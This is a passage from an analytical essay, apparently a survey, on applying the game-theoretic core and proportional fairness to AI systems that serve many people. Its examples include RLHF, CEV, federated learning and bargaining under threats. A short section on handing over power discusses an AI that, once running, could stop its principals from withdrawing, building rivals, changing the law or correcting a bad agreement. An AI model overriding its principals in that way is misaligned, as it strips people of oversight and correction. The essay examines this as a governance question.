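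- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group's size limits how much probability it can win for its favourite by misreporting.

The new method satisfies all four conditions. RLHF and NLHF fail the last two, and in the street example both give B no chance, although four of the ten like it best. The new method gives A and B about 71 percent of their proportional chances. It can't always do that well, because no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional chance when there are M options, which is 10 percent with 20 options.

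The method can satisfy the Pareto condition and still choose a lottery that all ten would reject, because the condition compares options one at a time. No letter is worse than another for everybody, but a different mixture would be better for everybody than the mixture of the three. Proportional alignment also considers only favourites. It gives C some probability because C might be somebody's favourite, not because C is a good compromise.

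Kim and colleagues tested how proportional and how popular each method's choices were, training the methods on samples of 100,000 comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons, but RLHF gave no probability to at least one film that had supporters. The new method's choices won only 60 percent of comparisons, but it gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional chance of being chosen. A setting that favours the most popular options gradually moves the new method's results towards RLHF's.

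The benefit was less clear for language models. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to name a favourite colour for 1,000 simulated people. The least well represented colour got about 9 percent of its proportional chance under the new method and almost none under DPO. On a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, the new method reached 50 percent for groups with different tastes in style, and DPO reached 38 percent. For groups with different levels of expertise, the new method reached 14 percent and DPO reached 13 percent.

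### Conditions on a rule and conditions on an outcome

Monotonicity and resistance to misreporting describe how a rule's choice changes when people's reports change. To check them, we have to know what the rule would choose for other sets of preferences, called profiles in social choice theory. The core is a condition on the outcome for one profile, so we can check whether the four residents could object to letter A even if we don't know how the model came to write it.

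The most famous conditions of the first kind are Kenneth Arrow's. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, Arrow required a rule to produce a consistent ranking for every profile, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all three conditions. It can still fail the core test, because if the dictator is one of the six, the result is A, which the four can block.

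The condition about pairs has a practical use that the core test lacks. Suppose somebody adds a clumsy draft of letter C that everyone values slightly less than C. If the residents always report even slight preferences, C now wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A, 60 percent with B and every comparison with the draft. Its Borda score rises to 0.67, while A's stays at 0.6. A reward model would switch from A to C, although nobody has changed their mind about either letter.

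The switch would also mean that the six could object instead of the four. The core would stay the same, because everyone prefers the better version of C to the draft. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but its guarantee requires annotators to split almost evenly between near-duplicates, which they don't do here.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three respected voting methods choose three different winners from the same rankings. If voters value their last choice at 0, 11 of them get nothing from the first winner, 8 from the second and 4 from the third. Under proportional shares, any voter who gets nothing from a winner could object to that winner alone, because even a 1/23 chance of an outcome they prefer is worth more than nothing. Changing the voting method would not help unless the new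 method could choose a lottery.

Some classical conditions do apply to a single profile. Condorcet consistency, for example, requires a rule to choose any option that beats every other by a majority. On the street, every rule that satisfies this condition chooses A, which gives the four a reason to object. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that no rule can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and population-proportional alignment. A developer who wants to protect minorities through proportional alignment therefore can't guarantee that a majority favourite always wins.

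### What comparisons reveal about who would object

If every resident valued C at 0.65 instead of 0.55, their rankings would stay the same, but the six would no longer object to C, because their share of the decision is worth only 0.6 to each of them. If C were worth 0.2, the only lottery in the core would be a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B, which all ten reject when C is worth 0.55. So no single lottery is in the core for every set of values that fits these rankings.

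Coalitions can have more to gain from blocking when there are more options. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), any rule based only on rankings of m options will sometimes leave a coalition able to multiply all its members' utilities by (log₂ m)/8 using its proportional share. The best rules come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound grows slowly and reaches 2 only at 65,536 options, but a language model can easily write more replies than that.

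Pooled comparisons contain even less information than rankings. They can't distinguish the street where four people like B best from the one where four like C best. Asking each resident whether they prefer C to A and whether they prefer C to B would be enough to tell the streets apart, as long as each person's two answers were kept together. Nobody on the original street would choose C both times, while four people on the other street would.

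Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe each reply by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features. A reply's utility for a person is the weighted sum. Every comparison then asks whether a person likes a certain change in features, which we can write as a vector q. If we choose q at random, count it when the person likes the change and count zero otherwise, the average is

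c × (the person's weights),

where c depends only on the number of features. Averaging over many people, with one question each, gives the average person's weights, and these are enough to find the reply with the highest total utility.

A developer can't always tell what people disagree about from the share who choose each answer. Suppose half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Every question then splits people evenly, whether they disagree about politics or punctuation.

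Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. Two answers from the same person help show which preferences go together. In a dispute about closing streets, for example, someone who likes one change that favours closures will tend to like another. One comparison per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. Once developers know the distribution, they can calculate which groups would object to a reply and how large those groups are.

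The claim that one comparison is enough to maximise the total seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average utility. The results differ because Ge and colleagues assume that the developer can ask about any combination of features and that every person's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more strongly than anybody else. The equal-length assumption is doubtful for calculating a total, since some people may care far more than others. It matters less for the core test, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same number doesn't change the ex-ante core.

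Forced choices can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. People who see no difference between two replies still have to pick one, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when such answers are indistinguishable from lasting differences in what people want. An even split might come from two opposed camps, both of which could object, or from a population that doesn't care. Letting annotators report a tie would help distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources of information, such as which of three replies people think is best or how long they take to choose.

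The developer could find out whether the six residents object to C with one question, asking each of them whether they prefer C for certain or a lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B. If C is worth 0.55 to them, they will choose the lottery, and if it is worth 0.65, they will choose C. The question works because B is worth 0 to the six, so the lottery is worth exactly what they can claim. In general, comparisons measure only differences between options, so the developer must also include the outcome that counts as zero, such as a refusal to answer, among the options people compare.

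## Whether being unblocked makes an outcome right

A developer who has asked the residents enough questions knows which groups would object to each letter, but still needs a reason to take those objections into account. Defenders of the core can offer a prudential reason, based on what people will do, or a moral one, based on what they can fairly complain about.

The prudential argument has three premises:

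- A coalition that can block an arrangement will sooner or later leave it or overturn it.
- This breakdown would cost more than preventing it.
- The AI can prevent it, because at least one unblocked arrangement is available.

The AI should therefore choose an unblocked arrangement.

The moral argument has two premises:

- If a coalition could do better for all its members on its own, those members have a justified complaint.
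- A legitimate AI leaves nobody with a justified complaint if it can avoid doing so.

A legitimate AI therefore chooses an unblocked outcome whenever there is one.

Both arguments give reasons to avoid blocked outcomes, but neither shows that an unblocked outcome is right. Showing that would require the converse premise that a group has a complaint only if it could do better by itself. A developer who defends a model by reporting that it passes the test also relies on this premise.

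### Whether groups would leave

The prudential argument is strongest when the parties are few and have alternatives. If three companies share an agent and two of them could do better with their own, they will probably cancel the contract. Treutlein has a related worry about distant agents who can't communicate. If some of them would gain from a smaller compromise among themselves, all of them have to work out who will cooperate with whom, which makes any compromise harder to reach.

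In other settings, it is doubtful that groups will leave. Members of a coalition have to find each other, agree on a plan and pay for it. With proportional shares, the six residents would gain only 0.05 each by blocking letter C, and few people would build a rival model for that. A defender of the stability criterion can subtract the effort and expense of leaving from what a coalition can secure. But the four residents could never build a model either, so letter A would then count as stable even though it leaves them with nothing, because the prudential argument protects only groups that can credibly threaten to leave.

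The premise about losses also needs checking case by case. Letter A is worth 6 in total, and the Nash welfare lottery over A and C is worth about 5.56. If a breakdown means no letter goes out, and the developer cares about the total, A is the better choice unless the chance of a breakdown is above 7 percent.

A breakdown can even be a good thing. If two suppliers use a shared agent to stop competing, their customers gain when the arrangement collapses, so an agent that makes the arrangement more stable harms those customers.

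### One left glove and two right gloves

The glove market is a standard example in game theory, and it is awkward for the moral argument. One person owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for 10, and a single glove is worthless. Call the left-glove owner's share x₀ and the other two shares x₁ and x₂. There is only one pair to sell, so

x₀ + x₁ + x₂ = 10.

The left-glove owner and the first right-glove owner can earn 10 without the second, so they will leave unless their combined share, x₀ + x₁, is at least 10. That leaves nothing for the second right-glove owner. By the same reasoning, the first gets nothing either, so the only division in the core gives all 10 to the left-glove owner.

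The imbalance can be tiny. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves, each owner of a left glove gets 10 and each owner of a right glove gets nothing, because the others could still make 1,000 pairs without any one of them. With two fewer right gloves, the result would reverse.

This is a reasonable prediction, since a right-glove owner who asks for 3 will lose the sale to one who accepts 2, and so on down. It is much weaker as a moral claim. Suppose the AI dividing the money gives 6 to the left-glove owner and 2 to each of the others. The left-glove owner and one right-glove owner can block this division, because it gives them 8 between them and they could have 10 on their own. They may fairly ask why they should pay the third person, whose glove nobody needs. But the left-glove owner's only reason for paying nothing to the seller who supplies the other half of the pair is that someone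 else would sell for less.

Other rules divide the money less harshly. Under the Shapley value, each player gets the average amount they add when the players arrive in random order. The left-glove owner adds 10 unless they arrive first, so they get 6.67, and the other two get 1.67 each. The right-glove owners could also improve their position by agreeing to sell only as a pair. The left-glove owner would then face a single seller, and any division would be possible. This agreement doesn't change the core, because the core counts only what a coalition can secure by itself, not what it can withhold from others, and two right gloves earn nothing by themselves.

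A defender of the core can reply that the core takes people's holdings as given, so an unfair result comes from unfair holdings. If each owner were entitled to a third of the proceeds whatever glove they held, only an equal division would be stable. The defender can therefore keep the first moral premise despite the glove market, but only after somebody has decided what each person is entitled to, and whether the outcome is right depends mostly on that decision.

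### Threats

People can also improve their position by making others' alternatives worse. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* shows how a respectable bargaining rule, the CoCo value, can reward this. The rule applies to players who can pay each other. It sets their fallbacks by imagining a contest in which each player tries to maximise their own utility minus the other's, then splits the gains from cooperation equally. Suppose one player acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The fallbacks become $0 and −$1,000, so cooperating gains $1,000, and the weapon's owner can demand half of that without ever using the weapon.

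Nash made a similar proposal in 1953, in which bargainers choose their fallbacks with the later agreement in mind. Treutlein gives an example without payments. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entries are their payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If each player does what is best for themselves, player 1 chooses bottom, player 2 chooses middle, and each gets 3. With that as the fallback, the product of their gains is largest at top and left, where both get 4. But player 2 can threaten to choose right, which would lower player 2's payoff by only 1 and player 1's by 6. With −3 and 2 as the fallbacks, the product is largest when player 2 gets 4.75 and player 1 gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 player 1 would have got without bargaining.

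Threats affect the core differently. Player 2 would get only 2 by choosing right, so it can't block anything that way, but its threat to do so can stop player 1 from blocking. Under the alpha-core's worst-case assumption, player 1 can secure only −3, so the agreement at 2.5 and 4.75 is stable. If player 1 can count on player 2 to act in its own interest, player 1 can secure 3 and block that agreement.

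A defender of the core can exclude threats by choosing the right assumption about outsiders, as Treutlein does with the A-core. Treutlein regards agreements reached under threat as coerced and thinks rational agents should refuse to give in, even when the other side has committed to carrying out the threat. Diffractor suggests taking a fallback seriously only if each side would want to carry out its part once negotiations had failed. More exactly, the fallback should be a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan (possibly using a shared random signal) that nobody can gain by abandoning alone.

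Diffractor points out two gaps in this idea. A game usually has many such plans, with no obvious way to choose a fair one. And with more than two players, the value of a coalition depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting. A reader of the post added that people would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. For example, a company could train its agent to enjoy revenge, which would make the agent's threats sincere. Another suggestion was to use whatever would happen if bargaining failed, but nobody finds that out if people reach an agreement.

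Treutlein also mentions the ROSE value, Diffractor's later attempt at a solution. In the simplest case, Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. If Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, Alice pays him just enough that he still ends up with $41 when he does what is best for the two of them together. Bob gains nothing from a button that lets him destroy a fixed amount of Alice's utility, whatever else he does. A player can still gain something from more complicated threats, which hurt the other side only if it refuses to cooperate, but the gain depends on what the threatener gets out of the deal and no longer grows with the harm.

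Excluding threats also has a drawback. As Treutlein notes, the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what we take as the default. Workers on strike lose their wages, and many would go back to work if they knew their employer would never give in. By Diffractor's standard their strike is a threat, and so is the right-glove owners' refusal to sell separately. Many people think strikes are legitimate, and a rule that excludes them would take power away from the weak as well as from extortionists.

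### Those who cannot block anything

Small children, animals and people not yet born can't leave an arrangement or threaten anyone. If V(S) describes actual power, an outcome that ignores them completely can be in the core. The prudential argument gives an AI no reason to change that outcome. The converse premise implies that those ignored have no complaint, which is a good reason to reject it.

Proportional entitlement does better, because a person can have a share of the decision without being able to use it. Suppose two small children also live on the street and would benefit from letter A as much as the six do. If all twelve have equal shares, the Nash welfare lottery gives A a 26 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

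Somebody has to exercise the children's shares for them. If the parents belong to the six, the four may suspect them of using their children's shares to get what they themselves want. The four would have less reason to suspect an independent guardian. The AI could instead estimate the children's interests, but it would then be judging complaints against its own choices.

Equal shares are harder to defend for animals. Chickens outnumber people, so one share each would give chickens a majority of the shares, and the core doesn't determine how much smaller a chicken's share should be. Future people raise a different problem. Their number may depend on which outcome the AI chooses, in which case we can't calculate anybody's proportional share before the choice is made. Somebody who will exist only under one policy also can't do better under another, however bad their life is, so they have no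 complaint under the first moral premise.

Including some of these groups while leaving out others is hard to do consistently. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that a very advanced AI pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means doing what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that they would then agree. Yudkowsky would count all living humans equally, including young children and remote tribes that have never heard of AI. His reasons are that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will be around in the future, that their relatives might object, and that "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw.

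Yudkowsky would leave out other mammals. He argues that people could be wrong about how much animals matter, and that an animal's extrapolated wishes might be very strange. People who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, and if people would decide on reflection that animals deserve more, the AI would find that out. He adds that other mammals aren't supporting the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out, but babies aren't supporting it and won't get angry either. His argument that the AI would find out what people would want on reflection holds up better, though it makes an animal's protection depend entirely on what humans would come to want.

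### Preferences about other people

A coalition may want to harm people outside it. Suppose 51 percent of a population would find it mildly pleasant if a powerful AI hurt the other 49 percent. If any majority can decide, this majority would block every outcome in which the AI leaves the minority alone. In ordinary politics it would hesitate, since persecuting nearly half the country risks a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI might remove that risk, and then even a weak preference would be enough for the majority to act.

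Giving minorities more power doesn't necessarily help. One version of CEV uses Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain on everyone's behalf and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in it. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. Each of the others then expects

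0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if bargaining fails. They would rather have no future at all, worth 0. The 1 percent can therefore demand that all resources go to their own projects in return for not creating hell, and everyone else has a reason to accept.

The ex-ante core is empty in this case, as it can be whenever some people value an outcome below zero. If the 1 percent value hell at 1 and the good future at 0, they can insist on at least a 1 percent chance of hell. The others can claim an expected value of 0.99, but that chance of hell would leave them with at most −0.01. The core is empty partly because the test treats a wish to torture people like any other wish.

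The obvious response is to deny that such people have a justified complaint and to remove hostile preferences before applying the test. This is hard because someone may want heretics punished as a matter of justice, without wanting anybody to suffer for its own sake, and a developer can't list every belief that leads to harm. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would fail because, among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, is worse for somebody than the alternatives.

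Another proposal is to give each person real influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he didn't like it, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, while one that gives Dave this influence would leave him alone.

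We can express the same idea through V(S). If Dave is one of ten people with equal shares and the other nine want to change him, he is entitled to only a 10 percent chance of staying as he is. If we instead assume that he can always secure being left alone, he can block any outcome that changes him, and no group that excludes him can secure such an outcome. The core then protects Dave because we have given him a right, so the proposal is about how to assign rights.

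Giving people influence over preferences about themselves works best when a preference is clearly about one person. If Dave's knuckle-cracking keeps a colleague awake, the colleague can say that the dispute is about their sleep. Each of the three letters affects all ten residents, so this influence would settle very little in that case. Defenders of the proposal regard it as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

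### One person with a great deal to lose

Utilitarians' most serious objection is that an outcome can be in the core even if it involves an enormous loss. Suppose a hundred people share an AI that has to choose between two schedules. On a common scale, schedule X is worth 1 to each of 99 people and 0 to the last, who would die. Schedule Y is worth 0.9 to each of the 99 and 1,000 to the last, who would live.

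A utilitarian chooses Y, which is worth 1,089 in total compared with 99 for X. But with proportional shares, the 99 can claim 0.99 each, so they block Y. The ex-ante core contains only lotteries that give Y a chance between 1 and 10 percent. The Nash welfare lottery gives it 10 percent, which leaves a 90 percent chance that one person dies so that each of the others can have an extra 0.1. Changing the 1,000 to a million would not affect this, since the ex-ante core does not depend on the scale of each person's utilities.

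Hardly anyone needs a precise scale to tell a death from a small inconvenience, though someone who distrusts comparisons between people may accept this result as a consequence of avoiding them. The case also casts doubt on the first moral premise, because the 99 could do better with their own share of the decision, yet it would be odd to call their complaint justified.

Unequal shares could avoid this result. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and uses this to defend some randomness in algorithmic decisions. Suppose the last person's claim counts w times as much as each of the others'. The weighted version of Nash welfare then gives Y a probability of

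w / (9.9 + 0.1w),

which reaches 1 when w is 11. The 99 now hold 90 percent of the shares and can claim 0.9 each, exactly what Y gives them, so they no longer have an objection. But somebody has to judge that the claim is eleven times as strong. This requires the comparison between people that the core was supposed to make unnecessary.

Yudkowsky expects a similar result from bargaining over many decisions. People who feel strongly about an issue can use much of their limited influence on it, so a small minority that strongly opposes hurting animals could prevail over a majority that hardly cares. This would help the last person only if the other decisions gave them enough to trade with.

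Counting the strength of preferences can also go wrong. One way to put people on a common scale is to adjust everyone's utilities to have a variance of 1 across the available options. If there are a million options, a fanatic who values exactly one and considers the rest equally worthless then has a gap of about 1,000 between their best and worst options. Someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of 2, so the fanatic could outvote nearly 500 such people. This advantage grows with the number of options, and an advanced AI may have a great many. Utilitarians can say that equalizing variance is a bad way to measure wellbeing, but they then have to supply a better one.

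### Complaints based on reasons

Contractualists, who hold that an action is right if we can justify it to everyone it affects, also care about complaints, but in a different sense. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models moral evaluation as a hypothetical negotiation in which each affected person gives reasons for or against an action, based on values such as wellbeing. The framework compares the strength of these reasons to find out whether anyone could reasonably reject the action, without considering what a person could achieve by leaving.

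On some versions of contractualism, we compare individuals' complaints without adding them up. Between the two schedules, the last person loses 1,000 under X and nobody loses more than 0.1 under Y, so Y is easy to justify. On the street, each of the four would lose 0.55 if the model chose A instead of C, and each of the six would lose 0.45 if it chose C instead of A. The four have the stronger complaint, which favours C, even though the six can block C with their proportional share. Someone who accepts this comparison therefore has to say that the six's objection isn't good enough, although they could act on it.

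Contractualism can also apply to the principles an AI follows instead of its individual decisions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main challenge is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) call this the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two common goals, making AI follow human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when an AI affects many parties and don't adequately address the need to justify its operation to the people it influences. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes instead.

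On this view, the four residents might have no complaint about letter A if they had a fair say in the rule that led to it, but they might have one about a letter in the core if the developer had chosen the core without asking anyone. Coalitional stability would be one of the principles people could adopt, and they might adopt it for disputes over tone but reject it when lives are at stake.

The result depends on what counts as a fair process. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* draws on John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. A resident behind this veil who assumes an equal chance of being any of the ten would have an expected utility of 0.6 from always choosing A, about 0.556 from the Nash welfare lottery and 0.55 from C. If they maximise expected utility, they choose A, as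 a utilitarian would. If they want to avoid the worst position, they choose C. Neither approach leads to the lottery, although it is the only one of the three that no coalition with a proportional share can block.

A group could also object to the process itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises this difficulty when it asks who should decide the scope of each party's claims. It favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. But people who disagree about a letter may also disagree about how to deliberate, and a coalition could reject one process because it would do better under another. A contractualist would have to assess the reasons for that objection too, not just count the people who share it.

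### Equal weight or bargaining power

The two arguments for stability conflict in the dispute over whom CEV should count, and how much. Yudkowsky defends equal weight partly on moral grounds, arguing that extrapolating only one's friends' volition would be unfair to everyone else. He also makes a strategic argument. People who can't agree on anything more complicated might still settle on one equal share for every living person, because it is the obvious choice (a Schelling point, in game theory). If Alice demands that the AI follow her wishes instead of Bob's, she can offer Carol little that an equal share wouldn't also give Carol.

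Some supporters of CEV take the strategic argument further and treat the whole question as one of coordination. They argue that a project needs the cooperation of humans but not of animals, so only humans have to be part of the agreement. Sceptics answer that the same reasoning leads to a much smaller group, because a project needs cooperation from governments and AI companies far more than from most of the world's population. A real bargain would therefore probably give heads of state and company employees much more than an equal share.

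Supporters of equal weight reply that bargaining over unequal shares would give everyone a reason to race for control of the technology, and that the race could harm all of them more than accepting equality would. They also think that a simple rule is easier to check. If they are right about the race, the powerful might not block equal weight, because acting by themselves would still expose them to the damage from it. This reply would fail if a government and a company could build the AI safely without anyone else.

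Yudkowsky's own proposal makes some allowance for power. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes, weighting them equally. It would then extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, who could accept or reject the whole result without amending it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. Yudkowsky intends this to protect against a majority that would, for example, want to enslave conscious artificial beings. In the language of the core, only the contributors can block an outcome, and they can block any outcome they like less than having no such AI.

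An AI that gives everyone equal weight may pass the test when V(S) describes what people are entitled to, even if a government and a company have the means and the motive to replace it.

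## What the test asks of an AI with several principals

A government that can replace an AI can directly block its choices. Most principals have weaker means, and what a coalition can secure depends on which means it uses.

- Its members can stop using a service. Each of them can usually do this alone, so leaving together gains them little, and the core requires hardly more than individual rationality.
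- They can withdraw their data or computing power. Berker and colleagues point out that organisations will stop contributing to a joint model if they can use their own resources to train one that suits them all better. As in the glove market, the harm to those who stay doesn't count in the coalition's favour.
- They can build a rival system, which gives them everything they want minus the cost. Few groups can pay it.
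- They can use the law. A group that wins a court case or a vote in parliament can change the AI for everybody, much as a majority of the residents could impose letter A.

### Leaving a shared training project

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without handing over their data. Each computes changes to the model from its own data, and a server combines the changes. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the core to this setting. An organisation's utility uᵢ(θ) from a model θ is a constant minus the model's average error (its loss) on that organisation's data, where the constant must exceed the largest possible loss. Blocking works as in the ex-ante core, with models in place of lotteries. When a coalition S of the n organisations compares another model with the current one, it therefore counts only |S|/n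 of each member's utility from the other model.

Because of the factor |S|/n, the rule describes what a coalition is entitled to rather than when it would actually gain by leaving. Suppose two of three hospitals get 0.9 each from the joint model and could get 0.95 each by training a model without the third. Two thirds of 0.95 is only 0.63, so they have no valid objection, even though they would do better by leaving. The rule also lets a coalition propose any model, including one that its own data could never produce.

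If each organisation's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the model with the largest product of utilities is core-stable. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues' training method, CoreFed, searches for this model by weighting each organisation's updates by 1/uᵢ, where uᵢ is that organisation's utility, so organisations that the model serves badly count for more. A weighted version could give more weight to organisations that contribute more data.

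For neural networks, the guarantee is only approximate, and it covers only alternatives close to the trained model. A coalition that trained its own network from scratch could end up with one too different for the guarantee to cover.

One test used three organisations and a fairly large image classifier. The standard method, which averages everyone's changes, gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, and CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The first organisation could have blocked the standard model by itself, since a third of its CoreFed utility is 0.54, which is more than 0.25. The test gives weaker evidence about whether a coalition could block CoreFed's model, because the researchers compared it only with the standard one and didn't search for other models that a coalition might prefer.

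The choice of constant matters as much here as the choice of zero did for the residents. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues describe three organisations, the third of which has poor data. With illustrative numbers, one model gives them losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and a second gives them 10, 10 and 900. The researchers consider the first model fairer and say that the first two organisations would block the second. But if these are the only two models, and each organisation's utility is a constant just over 1,000 minus its loss, the first two organisations get about 990 each from the second model. They can't block it, because they can claim only two thirds of the 999 each would get from the first. The third organisation gets almost nothing from the first model and can block it by claiming a third of the roughly 100 it would get from the second. The first two could block the second model only if their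 constant were below 28.

### When the members of a coalition are competitors

In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) model firms that exchange data to improve their predictions while competing for the same customers. A coalition can literally leave the exchange, but it can then use only its own members' data. It expects the outsiders to share all their data with one another, which is the worst outcome they can cause for it.

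If every customer goes to the most accurate firm, and firms that tie split the market, a stable exchange always exists. With three similar firms, two can share all their data and take half the market each. The third can't tempt either of them away, because a firm would switch only for more than half the market. To get that, it would have to be strictly more accurate than the third firm, which would then have no customers.

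The result changes if less accurate firms keep some customers. Tang and colleagues give firm i a market share of

g(Pᵢ) / (sum of g(Pⱼ) over all firms),

where Pᵢ is its accuracy and g is an increasing function. In their main example, accuracy is simply the amount of data a firm receives from others, and a firm that receives none has no customers. The third firm can now offer all its data to one of the others for a little in return. The partner takes nearly the whole market, and the third firm gets a small share instead of nothing.

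Any two of the three firms can divide the whole market in any proportion, so the core is empty. If all three share everything, each has a third of the market, and two of them can leave and take half each, which is 1.5 times as much. Tang and colleagues prove that no exchange among the three reduces the largest possible improvement below 1.5 times. With g(x) = x, this figure approaches about 1.21 as the number of firms grows.

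The proposed remedy is for every coalition, including any that breaks away, to pool its revenue and divide it equally among its members. A stable arrangement can then be found by picking the coalition with the highest guaranteed revenue per member, having its members share all their data, and repeating the process with the remaining firms. The result is stable because, in any coalition that might break away, the member placed first has no reason to leave. All the coalition's other members were still available when that member was placed, so the group chosen at that point must have offered at least as much revenue per member.

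But with three similar firms, the procedure picks a pair and leaves the third with nothing. Equal sharing works because it stops the third firm from accepting a small share in return for its data. Firms could agree to such a rule in a contract, but the rule would also have to bind any new partnership that departing firms form.

### One system or several

Conitzer and colleagues compare disagreement about an AI to a group that can't agree on a restaurant. The group can split up instead of making a minority eat somewhere it really dislikes. Developers could likewise build a system for each country from its own citizens' feedback, or collect everybody's feedback first and then form groups. With the second approach, a blocking coalition would be a natural candidate for its own system.

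This works if people have to live only with the system they chose. If the six and the four disagreed about a chatbot's tone, two chatbots would give everyone their favourite. But if they sent two letters to the council, both groups would have to live with its decision. Suppose the council picked one letter at random, with chances proportional to the number of signatures. That would amount to random dictatorship, so a single model using the Nash welfare lottery would be better for the four and no worse for the six.

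Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a system that the US federal government adopts for all its citizens, where having two systems would amount to splitting the country. They also warn that separate AIs with different goals may conflict. For some choices, a second system offers no protection. For example, if one group's AI publishes dangerous information, the other group's AI can't make it secret again. In such cases, a group's wish to leave is a reason to reconsider the joint decision, but not to build another system.

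### Before and after handing over power

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations deciding whether to build a very powerful AI together. If joint ownership isn't attractive enough, each will build its own, perhaps in a race that leaves less time for safety. Asking whose values the joint system should serve is then pointless, because nobody will build it. Before the joint system is built, a nation that could build an AI alone can insist on at least what that AI would give it, and a group of nations that could build one together can do the same.

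Once the AI is running, it may be able to stop its principals from withdrawing data, building a rival or changing the law. No coalition could then secure anything the AI opposed, so almost any efficient outcome would be in the core. A test of stability after the handover therefore has to use what each coalition could have secured before it, or an entitlement that doesn't depend on power.

Enforcement also has a legitimate use. The residents' lottery works only if nobody can demand a new draw, and companies may refuse to share an agent unless it will hold the others to their agreement. But an AI that can prevent principals from breaking a fair agreement can also prevent them from correcting a bad one. The principals could keep the right to shut the system down, but if each could do so alone, any of them could threaten a shutdown whenever a decision went against them. If a shutdown required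 a majority, the majority could keep running a system that treated everyone else badly.

### Principals with different beliefs

Principals who want the same thing may still disagree about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

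Alice and Bob could tell the robot to split the cake equally, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second instruction. Together they would therefore block the equal split.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could never carry out this bet. It would always split the cake unless one weight was at least twice the other, and above that ratio the same person would always get everything. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-efficient agent must instead change the weights as it learns. Principal j's weight after a series of observations is proportional to

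(j's starting weight) × (the probability that j's beliefs gave to those observations).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. When the principals share beliefs, the weights stay constant and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

If Alice and Bob regard the colours of successive cakes as independent, three red cakes raise Alice's weight to 729 times Bob's. Bob agreed to this in advance, but after the third cake he has a strong reason to leave. Critch and Russell say that such agreements help only if the principals still honour them once the bets are settled. They leave it to future work to model principals who keep some control over the agent.

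The bet is also questionable. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, it gives at least one of them a true expected utility of 15 or less, compared with 20 from the equal split. The bet looks better to both only because at least one of them is badly wrong about that chance. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. An AI that knew more than its principals might do better to tell them what it knew before settling their bets.

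### Principals who misreport what they want

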